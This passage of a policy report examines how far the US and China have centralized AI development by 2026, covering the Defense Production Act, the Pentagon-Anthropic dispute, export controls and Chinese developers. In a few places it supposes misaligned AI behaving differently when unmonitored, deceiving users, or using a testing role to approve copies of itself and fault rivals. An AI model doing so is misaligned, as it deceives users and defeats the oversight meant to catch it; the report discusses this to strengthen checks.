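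That deadline has not passed, but the leading companies were not moving towards a merger in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each filed in June to sell shares to the public, according to Schneier and Sanders. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said nationalization was not "super likely on the current trajectory", Futurism reported, though he has an obvious interest in the answer. Aschenbrenner would also say that the mood changes suddenly, so calm beforehand is little evidence against his prediction, which makes it hard to test before 2028.

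Forethought answers three arguments for inevitability in an appendix to its research note on a single Western project.

Economies of scale might leave only one developer if training becomes expensive enough. Forethought replies that rising costs reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. Suppose a leading model costs $100 billion to train and the market for such models is worth $250 billion. Two equal competitors would take in $125 billion each, and both would cover their costs. In a $150 billion market, they would take in $75 billion each, and one would have to give up. By this simple calculation, there is room for a second developer whenever total revenue is more than double the cost of training. The calculation overstates the room for competitors, because rivals also push prices down and shrink total revenue. On the other hand, Forethought expects competition to produce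 more innovation, and antitrust law discourages monopolies.

The first company to automate AI research might gain a decisive strategic advantage, pulling so far ahead that it ended up with all the power, even if no government merged AI projects. Forethought is very concerned about this but thinks governments could prevent it. They could put outside supervisors in the leading company or make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also force it to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (adjusted for better algorithms) of its best one. If computing power grows fourfold a year, a tenfold gap amounts to about 20 months of growth, or less once better algorithms are counted.

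Forethought believes that such measures could make the risk very low if governments carried them out well. That would be hard, because a government would have to act before the leader became too powerful to regulate, and each rival that bought the weights would give spies another place to steal them from. Forethought's reply does less to settle this argument than the other two.

The government will want a large role in developing AGI because it matters so much to national security. Forethought agrees, but a large role does not have to mean a single project.

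This last reply can be strengthened, because a government that wants control still has good reasons to avoid a merger. If it can direct three companies through contracts and orders, it gets most of what it wants without paying their staff, covering their losses or fighting their shareholders in court. It also avoids running a fast-moving research organization, which the people Harris and Harris interviewed thought it would do badly. Control without a merger still worries critics of state power. R Street's *The United States must reject government control of artificial intelligence* opposes "soft" forms of nationalization, such as government shareholdings, as well as outright ownership.

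Aschenbrenner might accept much of this. He expects a government project "in some form", and a group of contractors working closely with the Pentagon could count as one. On that reading his prediction is quite likely to come true, but it doesn't imply that the companies will merge. This matters for the risk of AI takeover, because separate companies might still catch one another's mistakes.

### Is AI like the atomic bomb?

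The comparison with the Manhattan Project works best if AI is mainly a weapon. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, an online reply to Aschenbrenner, accepts that AI will become extremely capable and essential to military competition, but denies that governments must therefore take over its development. It cites electricity, aerospace and the internet, which all became vital to armed forces without governments moving all the work into one secret programme.

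One reader of the reply objected that those industries have no single step that a government can easily control, whereas building a nuclear bomb requires enriching uranium, which is hard to do and possible to monitor. The reader thought AI has such a step too, because training needs an enormous cluster of chips and secret algorithms that only a few researchers know. This is a reasonable point about why a state could take control of AI, but a government that can monitor three large clusters has no need to combine them. Also, if Schneier and Sanders are right that free models are only months behind the best ones, controlling the largest clusters would hold back other developers for only a short time.

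Chessen and Martell make the broader objection that AGI will be a general-purpose technology. The Manhattan Project had a single goal, a bomb, and could succeed in secret. A country benefits from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through hospitals, schools, factories and the armed forces, which secrecy makes harder. They think that trying to restrict knowledge about AGI would probably fail, and that the secrecy would damage public trust. They cite nuclear power as a warning, saying it caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but never escaped its association with the bomb. They still want a large federal programme, but a public, civilian one like Apollo that funds safety research, energy and a variety of approaches to AI.

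Aschenbrenner answers that civilian uses can come later. Boeing built bombers for the military before it used the technology in the 707 airliner, and companies could likewise sell civilian AI once the dangerous period is over. But Boeing did not have to take a product away from existing customers. By 2026, businesses and more than a billion people were using AI. A government that reserved the best models for itself would anger many of them and cut off some of the revenue that pays for training. AI's usefulness in ordinary life is probably the strongest obstacle to a full merger in peacetime.

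A merger is therefore possible but far from inevitable. Aschenbrenner argues that if a project is coming anyway, it should start early, while there is time to secure the companies and prepare officials. Forethought accepts that reasoning and disputes only that a project is inevitable. If officials came to believe it was, they would have less reason to work on regulating several companies, which would make a merger more likely.

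A crisis such as a war, a financial crash or proof that China had stolen an important model could also overcome the obstacles quickly. Harris and Harris expect that if the government does start a project, it will recognize the need abruptly. Officials who had to merge several companies within weeks would have little time to design independent checks, so Harris and Harris want the rules for command and oversight ready in advance.

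## How much control has the United States taken over its AI companies?

So far, the American government has tried to control its AI companies without merging them. It has mostly used laws that Congress passed for other purposes, such as rationing metal in wartime and keeping sensitive technology away from hostile countries. Those laws are broad, and nobody knows how far they apply to AI models.

### What the law allows

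The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and gives the president two main ways to direct a company, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). The first is to put government orders ahead of everyone else's, which would give officials priority access to the same AI models that other customers use. Governments regularly use this power, and it is well established. The second is a broader power to compel contracts and control distribution, and it is much less tested. The government used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, but has barely used it otherwise, so courts have had few chances to set limits.

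How much the government can demand from an AI company under the Act depends largely on whether it wants an existing product or a new one. If officials demanded a model without the usage rules in the company's contract, they could argue that this is the same model on different terms, and the company could reply that it has never sold the model that way. Rozenshtein thinks the wording of the Act arguably favours the government here. A model retrained to remove its built-in restrictions would be much closer to a new product, and the Act does not clearly let officials demand one. Forced retraining is also more worrying for anyone concerned about misaligned AI, because it would change how a model behaves against the advice of the people who trained it.

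A company that disobeyed could face criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order. The government might not need to issue an order at all. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who observed that the government can sometimes get a result because it might have the authority, without anyone invoking the law.

The Act is also temporary. It was due to lapse on September 30, 2026, until Congress extended it in a stopgap funding bill, as the trade association ASA reported in *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. The president signed the bill in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Without another vote, the Act would lapse on December 11.

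Under export controls, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can impose this requirement on a single company through an "is-informed" letter, which the government does not publish. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

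The main limit on presidents comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which ended Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Truman had acted during the Korean War, with steelworkers about to strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him the power. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had the most influence since. He reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action, uncertain when it has been silent, and weakest when it is opposed. Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize factories during strikes in 1947, which left Truman in the weakest position.

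A president therefore could not take over OpenAI simply by announcing it. But *Youngstown* does not stop Congress from passing a law to take over the AI companies, as long as the government pays their owners fairly. It also does not stop a president from acting under an old law that seems broad enough. Most of the legal fights of 2026 have been about what such laws mean.

These limits make soft nationalization attractive, because officials can build it up in steps, from reporting rules to resident inspectors and board seats. That makes it hard to tell when regulation has become nationalization. In 2008, for example, federal regulators took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, but private investors still held shares in both.

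### The Genesis Mission

The government's own large AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but the two have little else in common. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, and to train AI models that speed up research in fields such as fusion energy and new materials.

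Trump needed no new power for this, because a president can direct a federal department. The AI companies took part by agreement. In December 2025, the Energy Department announced that 24 organizations had signed up, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They kept their staff, their models and their commercial work, so the mission is a federal project that runs alongside the private ones. It could later become the foundation for a full national project, which Harris and Harris would have the Energy Department oversee.

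### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government's first serious attempt to command an AI company arose from a contract with Anthropic, which had been one of its closest AI suppliers. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

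The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services must permit "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would exclude it from military work as a national security risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions because national security depended on Claude.

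Those two threats are hard to reconcile, and Hegseth carried out the first. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In March, Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, which is why two courts have reached opposite results.

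In the California case, which concerned the narrower law, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI and had denied it a fair hearing. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. Before the ruling, government lawyers had also told the court that the designation was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that they said military contractors could still use Claude for other work. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

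The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the case about the broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, it declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. On September 25, the court ruled for the government, two votes to one.

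Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes that ruling in detail. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic pointed out that it has no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority answered that Anthropic's training shapes how each new version behaves, and that the Pentagon will always need new versions. They accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

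By that reasoning, almost any developer that trains its models to refuse some requests could be a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate subversion, because the word appears in a list with terms such as "sabotage". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

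On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. The September ruling still stood when Morse wrote on November 20.

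The dispute matters to the risk of AI takeover mainly because it concerns who has the authority to decide whether a model is ready for a dangerous job. Anthropic told the government that its model was not ready, and the government looked for a different developer. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after Trump's ban, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Competition between companies, which is usually a reason to expect more independent checks, weakened one here because a company's refusal achieves less when another company will agree to do the work.

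The refusal would also have been weak in practice. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic's limits were only contractual. The company could not technically enforce them or directly see how the Pentagon used its model. If Claude began behaving strangely on a classified network, the people at Anthropic who understand it best might be among the last to find out.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The announcement put pressure on the Trump administration, which had promised not to burden AI companies with regulation. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

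Under the order, the government uses a classified process to test how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs much of the country's electronic spying, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order has no provisions on ownership, and it explicitly does not authorize a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models.

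The companies still had some bargaining power at this point. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump also had little legal authority to go further. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a president who tried to require permits without a law to support them.

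The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release the framework.

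The order is also poorly suited to the danger of misaligned AI. Its threshold depends on hacking skill, and its tests measure a model's abilities rather than its goals. A model capable of takeover would very likely be good at hacking, so officials would probably see it early. But they would be examining it because of its hacking skill, and the order doesn't require them to check whether it behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being monitored.

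### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used an existing law to impose a control that the order did not. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use the company's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day.

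Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safety guardrails and use their full hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the company was apparently Amazon. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

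The letter relied on two parts of export law. One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown considered the department's reading of both parts novel. The government had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet does not count as exporting it. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. In Jackson's terms, the department was at best acting where Congress had been silent.

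No court has settled the question. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the government soon began lifting the controls. On June 26, it let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). AI researchers use that word to mean that a model has the goals its developers intended, so a model could serve American interests in every test and still be misaligned.

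The episode offers some good news about the stopping step. One letter removed two of the world's most capable models from public use within a day, without a trial, a vote or force. Few people would have been sure beforehand that this was possible. It worked because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled and because Anthropic obeyed. It would not have worked on stolen or published weights, or on a system that officials depended on and did not want to lose. The order also had a drawback for safety, because for two weeks it kept some of Anthropic's own staff away from models they might have been able to fix.

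### The limits on GPT-5.6

On June 26, OpenAI announced that its new GPT-5.6 models would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had asked OpenAI not to open the models to everyone that day, and the company complied without waiting for a letter. Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned a full release.

The government only made a request, but it did so two weeks after the Commerce Department had shown what it could do to a company that released a model without its approval. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes OpenAI as acting under pressure from the administration. The step was temporary, as OpenAI had said it would be. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch.

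Nobody outside the two organizations knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, which makes an informal request harder to check than an order. A company can challenge an order in court, where a judge can ask officials to justify it, but if the company agrees to an informal request, no judge reviews it.

### Public shareholdings

The government could also gain influence by acquiring shares in AI companies. Sanders's plan for half the shares is the most ambitious version. Altman suggested a milder one in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, in which large companies would pay an annual tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares, into a fund owned by all adult Americans.

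Trump has already taken a public stake in a chipmaker. In August 2025, the government took about 10% of Intel, mostly in exchange for grant money that Intel was already due to receive, and Trump said he wanted more deals like it. The government got no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A similar stake in an AI company would give the Treasury a share of the profits but change little about who runs the company. With half the shares, whoever voted them could probably choose the directors. If the president voted them, public ownership would put the president in control of the company, whereas Altman's fund would spread the shares across the population.

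For frontier AI companies, this has only been discussed. But the idea has supporters on the left and the right, unlike most other forms of state control.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force," led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The announcement followed a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports.

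A task force has only the powers that its members' agencies already have, because a president cannot create new powers just by announcing them. The choice of leader may matter more. The NSA's director already decides which models count as covered, and the president's chief intelligence officer now coordinates policy. Intelligence agencies are good at protecting secrets and spotting foreign spies, but they have much less practice explaining their decisions to the public. Journalists and academics who might find a mistake usually cannot see the agencies' work.

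### Three bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law to replace these improvised powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on December 4. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

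The proposed bills differ in how much they would require of AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, a form of licensing that Trump's order avoids. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

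Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act would do the most to address misaligned AI, because evaluators inside a company could see a model before its release and a liable developer would have a financial reason to look for faults. All three bills rely on a regulator in the Commerce Department, which answers to the president, so the regulator could check the companies but might struggle to check a president who wanted a model released. The Center for American Progress wants any law to add public disclosure, court review and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule restrictions. Those additions would matter more if the government later ran a project itself.

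### Ordinary regulation or executive control?

Supporters of the government's actions can point out that states routinely restrict dangerous products. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until regulators approve it, and this is not generally considered nationalization. Mythos was very good at hacking, and officials had a specific warning that people could get around its guardrails. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that strongly opposes the administration, accepts that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

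Critics object mainly to the procedure. A drug company can read the rules, learn why it failed and appeal. Anthropic got a private letter after its models were already on sale, and the public saw neither the letter nor any standard that the models had broken. Transformer called this the worst kind of licensing system because it was arbitrary and applied after release. Just Security said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic when its rivals' models might have had similar flaws. The Pentagon was also trying to exclude Anthropic at the time, so people could reasonably wonder whether safety was the real motive.

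Secret rules also make abuse hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but if it did, the excluded party might have no way to find out.

The first reading is fairly persuasive about the export-control order's purpose, but the second is more persuasive about how the government has acted overall. The missing rules affect the risk of AI takeover as well as fairness. If a few officials decide which models may be released and rely on an AI system to test them, a misaligned system could approve copies of itself and find fault with its competitors. Rival companies would have a strong incentive to expose this pattern if the tests and the reasons for decisions were public. With a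 classified benchmark and an unpublished framework, they would see only that their own models kept failing.

### Which kinds of centralization have increased?

A common summary is that command and secrecy have changed the most, while several private companies still compete. The table compares December 2026 with autumn 2025.

| What can be centralized | Change | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of projects | None | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others still develop models separately |
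| Ownership | Almost none | Public shareholdings in frontier AI companies are still proposals |
| Command | Moderate | Officials delayed or withdrew the newest models of two companies, but did not direct what either one trained |
| Secrecy | Large for the government's rules, small for the companies' research | A classified benchmark, a private export order and an unpublished framework |
| Access | Large for a few weeks, then mostly reversed | Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 went to selected users or to nobody before their wider return |

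The summary is right about competition and ownership but needs more care on command, which the first section defined as deciding what to build and when to stop. The government has gained influence over when companies release their models and who gets them first. There is no public sign that it has told a company what to train, made two companies share their research or ordered anyone to stop a training run. The Defense Production Act might allow it to do some of this. Trump used the Act in 2026 for munitions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, and for petrol and diesel, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. He and Hegseth have threatened to use it against an AI company but are not publicly known to have done so.

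By 2026, the government was hiding its reasons for allowing or delaying the release of AI models, but companies still sold their models to the public, so outsiders could test them. Flaws are easier to detect this way than they would be if the government hid the research itself, as it did in the Manhattan Project. The flaw that led to the June order came to light because a separate company reported it to the government, and under a single national project there would be no separate company to do so.

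By the definition in the first section, the United States has begun a mild form of soft nationalization through orders and informal licences that have very little basis in law. The Commerce Department has not withdrawn its claim that export controls cover AI models and remote access to them, and the appeals court's ruling lets the defense secretary exclude a company for insisting on its own safety limits. Without Congress's approval, a later president could quickly abandon these measures or use the same claims to go much further.

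## Are China and the other democracies building single state projects?

As of December 2026, there is no public sign that China has a single national AI project, though Americans who want one for their own country often assume it does. China has several competing AI companies, which the ruling party could command if it chose to. Most democracies other than the United States are paying for computing power and leaving companies to build the models, though South Korea is preparing something closer to a single project.

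### Who builds AI in China

Five Chinese companies released major models in about a month in early 2026: Alibaba, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, ByteDance and Moonshot (Duffy, *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*). DeepSeek and Tencent also develop their own models, so China has at least seven serious developers.

The Chinese state mostly supplies what all the country's AI companies need. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, sums this up with an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." Officials plan wind farms, solar farms and nuclear power stations together with large clusters of data centres. Since 2022, they have been moving computing work to western provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper. Procurement rules and tax breaks guarantee some demand for chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers. Companies then compete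 to build the models, an arrangement Yu calls "managed pluralism". Provinces and cities also compete for talent and new industries.

The state also supplies a lot of the money. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, reports that state-affiliated investors provided more than 90% of the committed capital that one data company tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. These figures cover every industry, so the state's share of AI investment could be quite different. The money comes through many channels, including national funds, local investment vehicles and state-owned companies, which may have different goals.

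DeepSeek shows that an AI company can take outside money without giving up control. It raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in June 2026, and investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, according to The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). In October, it raised nearly $16 billion more. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* found that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. It isn't clear what influence, if any, they got in return.

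### What the party-state can order

The Communist Party can control a company without owning shares in it. A 2017 law requires every Chinese organization to cooperate with state intelligence work. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials can also act without much legal process. In November 2020, they halted the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized regulators.

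*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders, for security reasons, to avoid travelling to the United States. This suggests that the government worried about what they might reveal and had begun to treat their knowledge as a strategic asset, though it had not moved them into a state laboratory.

Beijing is also writing more formal rules. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not letting foreigners use one through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The US Commerce Department's June restrictions on Anthropic's models did cover remote access. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and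 the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until China adopts a final list.

In November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such a law could give officials power over training as well as release. So far, the published measures mainly control what companies offer the public, which chips they use and what they send abroad, and companies still seem to choose what to train.

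China's seven developers operate separately from one another, but they are free of party control only as long as the party allows it, so they do not provide seven independent checks. Engineers at Alibaba might well discover that a DeepSeek model had learned to deceive its users, but senior officials who depended on that model could order Alibaba to keep quiet.

### Why China gives its models away

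Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. Duffy reports that Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. More than 40% of the site's new adaptations of existing models are based on Alibaba's Qwen family.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that developers defend releasing open-weight models partly on security grounds, arguing that cybersecurity teams can inspect the models and adapt them for defence. Developers also have a commercial reason, since a company with fewer chips than its American rivals can still win users by giving its model away. The October draft protects this practice by exempting technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it promises simpler licences for open-source exports.

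Publishing model weights makes up for some of the checks missing within China. Foreign researchers can study a Chinese model's behaviour and publish their findings without Beijing's permission. But nobody can recall the weights if a model turns out to be dangerous. Companies can also keep their strongest models private, and foreign researchers couldn't study those.

### Is there a secret Chinese AGI programme?

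Claims about such a programme predate modern chatbots. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a race to AGI. Critics say the Commission never showed that China was racing too. The journalist Garrison Lovely made this objection within days, in an essay called *China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race*.

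*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at the University of Cambridge, gives the fullest version of the criticism. He concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of whom stand to gain investment or lighter regulation. He thinks the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) largely agrees, finding that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public".

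There is decent evidence on their side:

- **Official plans.** The AI Plus initiative, China's main AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, an introduction to Chinese security documents, describes it as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy and government, and not a single project. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does mention general AI, but only says that China will "explore development paths" towards it.
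- **Computing power.** Transformer found no concerted move to gather the country's chips in one place. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so a government that was serious about reaching AGI first would have a strong reason to pool them.
- **Openness.** In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission. In 2026, Chinese companies were still publishing model weights.

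The article in Transformer is by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors and draws on their joint research, so it should not count as separate confirmation of his conclusion. Its budget comparison is also already out of date. It compared the roughly $2 billion Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, but DeepSeek's October round alone was larger than Microsoft's investment. Chinese developers still have far less to spend than the biggest American ones.

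One reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that people who profit from a claim can still be right about it. Several Chinese companies openly want AGI. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeatedly told investors he was committed to it. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by jacquesthibs (2026). If AI does take over AI research, a company could, without any state programme, start the rapid progress that Americans fear, and the party could take control afterwards.

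Aschenbrenner could reply that he predicted China's leaders would "wake up" to AGI, so his argument does not require that they already have. Even if China is not racing now, American officials might want a project ready for when it starts. But an American project could itself prompt China to race. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that it is already racing spreads.

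None of this rules out a secret programme. Harris and Harris's sources thought the United States could not hide the power supply of a very large project, and China would face a similar problem. But satellite images of a new data centre in Inner Mongolia don't show what runs inside it, and China is building so many data centres that a secret one would not stand out. A team of a few hundred people at a military institute, using borrowed chips, might leave no public trace. A small secret programme is therefore quite possible, but one that had already absorbed most of the leading companies is very unlikely, because those companies keep releasing rival models. Foreign intelligence agencies may know more than they have published.

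### The Qiushi essay

In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, could produce AI with goals that conflict with human expectations, which could threaten human survival. jacquesthibs quotes the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs also notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

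The essay is modest evidence for Harari's hope that dictators will see the danger. It appeared in a journal that party officials read, so an official who wants to warn about a misaligned system now has a respectable source to cite. However, belief in an intelligence explosion is also the main reason to race. A leader who accepts that AI could improve itself very quickly might ask for better safeguards or demand that China build such AI first.

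Four days after the essay, Trump said he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of their meeting gave few details, so it is too early to say whether the agreement will change what either country builds.

### South Korea's move from a contest to a pooled project

South Korea's government began by encouraging competition. In June 2025, it launched a contest to build national AI models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the government first chose five teams and had cut them to three by August 2026, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Well-known developers such as Naver and Kakao missed out.

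The August cut was controversial. The ministry eliminated Motif Technologies, a startup that had scored 47 on a widely used index of model performance, while the three survivors had scored 37, 35 and 31. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company asked to see the detailed scores. The index was only part of the assessment, in which benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgements for 35 and users' ratings for 25. The ministry found Motif's model less usable than the others. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, reports that the vice minister declined to release the breakdown because it might harm the companies.

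By then, officials doubted that the contest could produce a frontier model. Anthropic's preview of Mythos in April had convinced them that the leaders were much further ahead than they had thought. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the government had to choose between giving more chips to competing companies and pooling everything in one effort. The companies in the contest told the government that competing at the frontier would require pooling resources.

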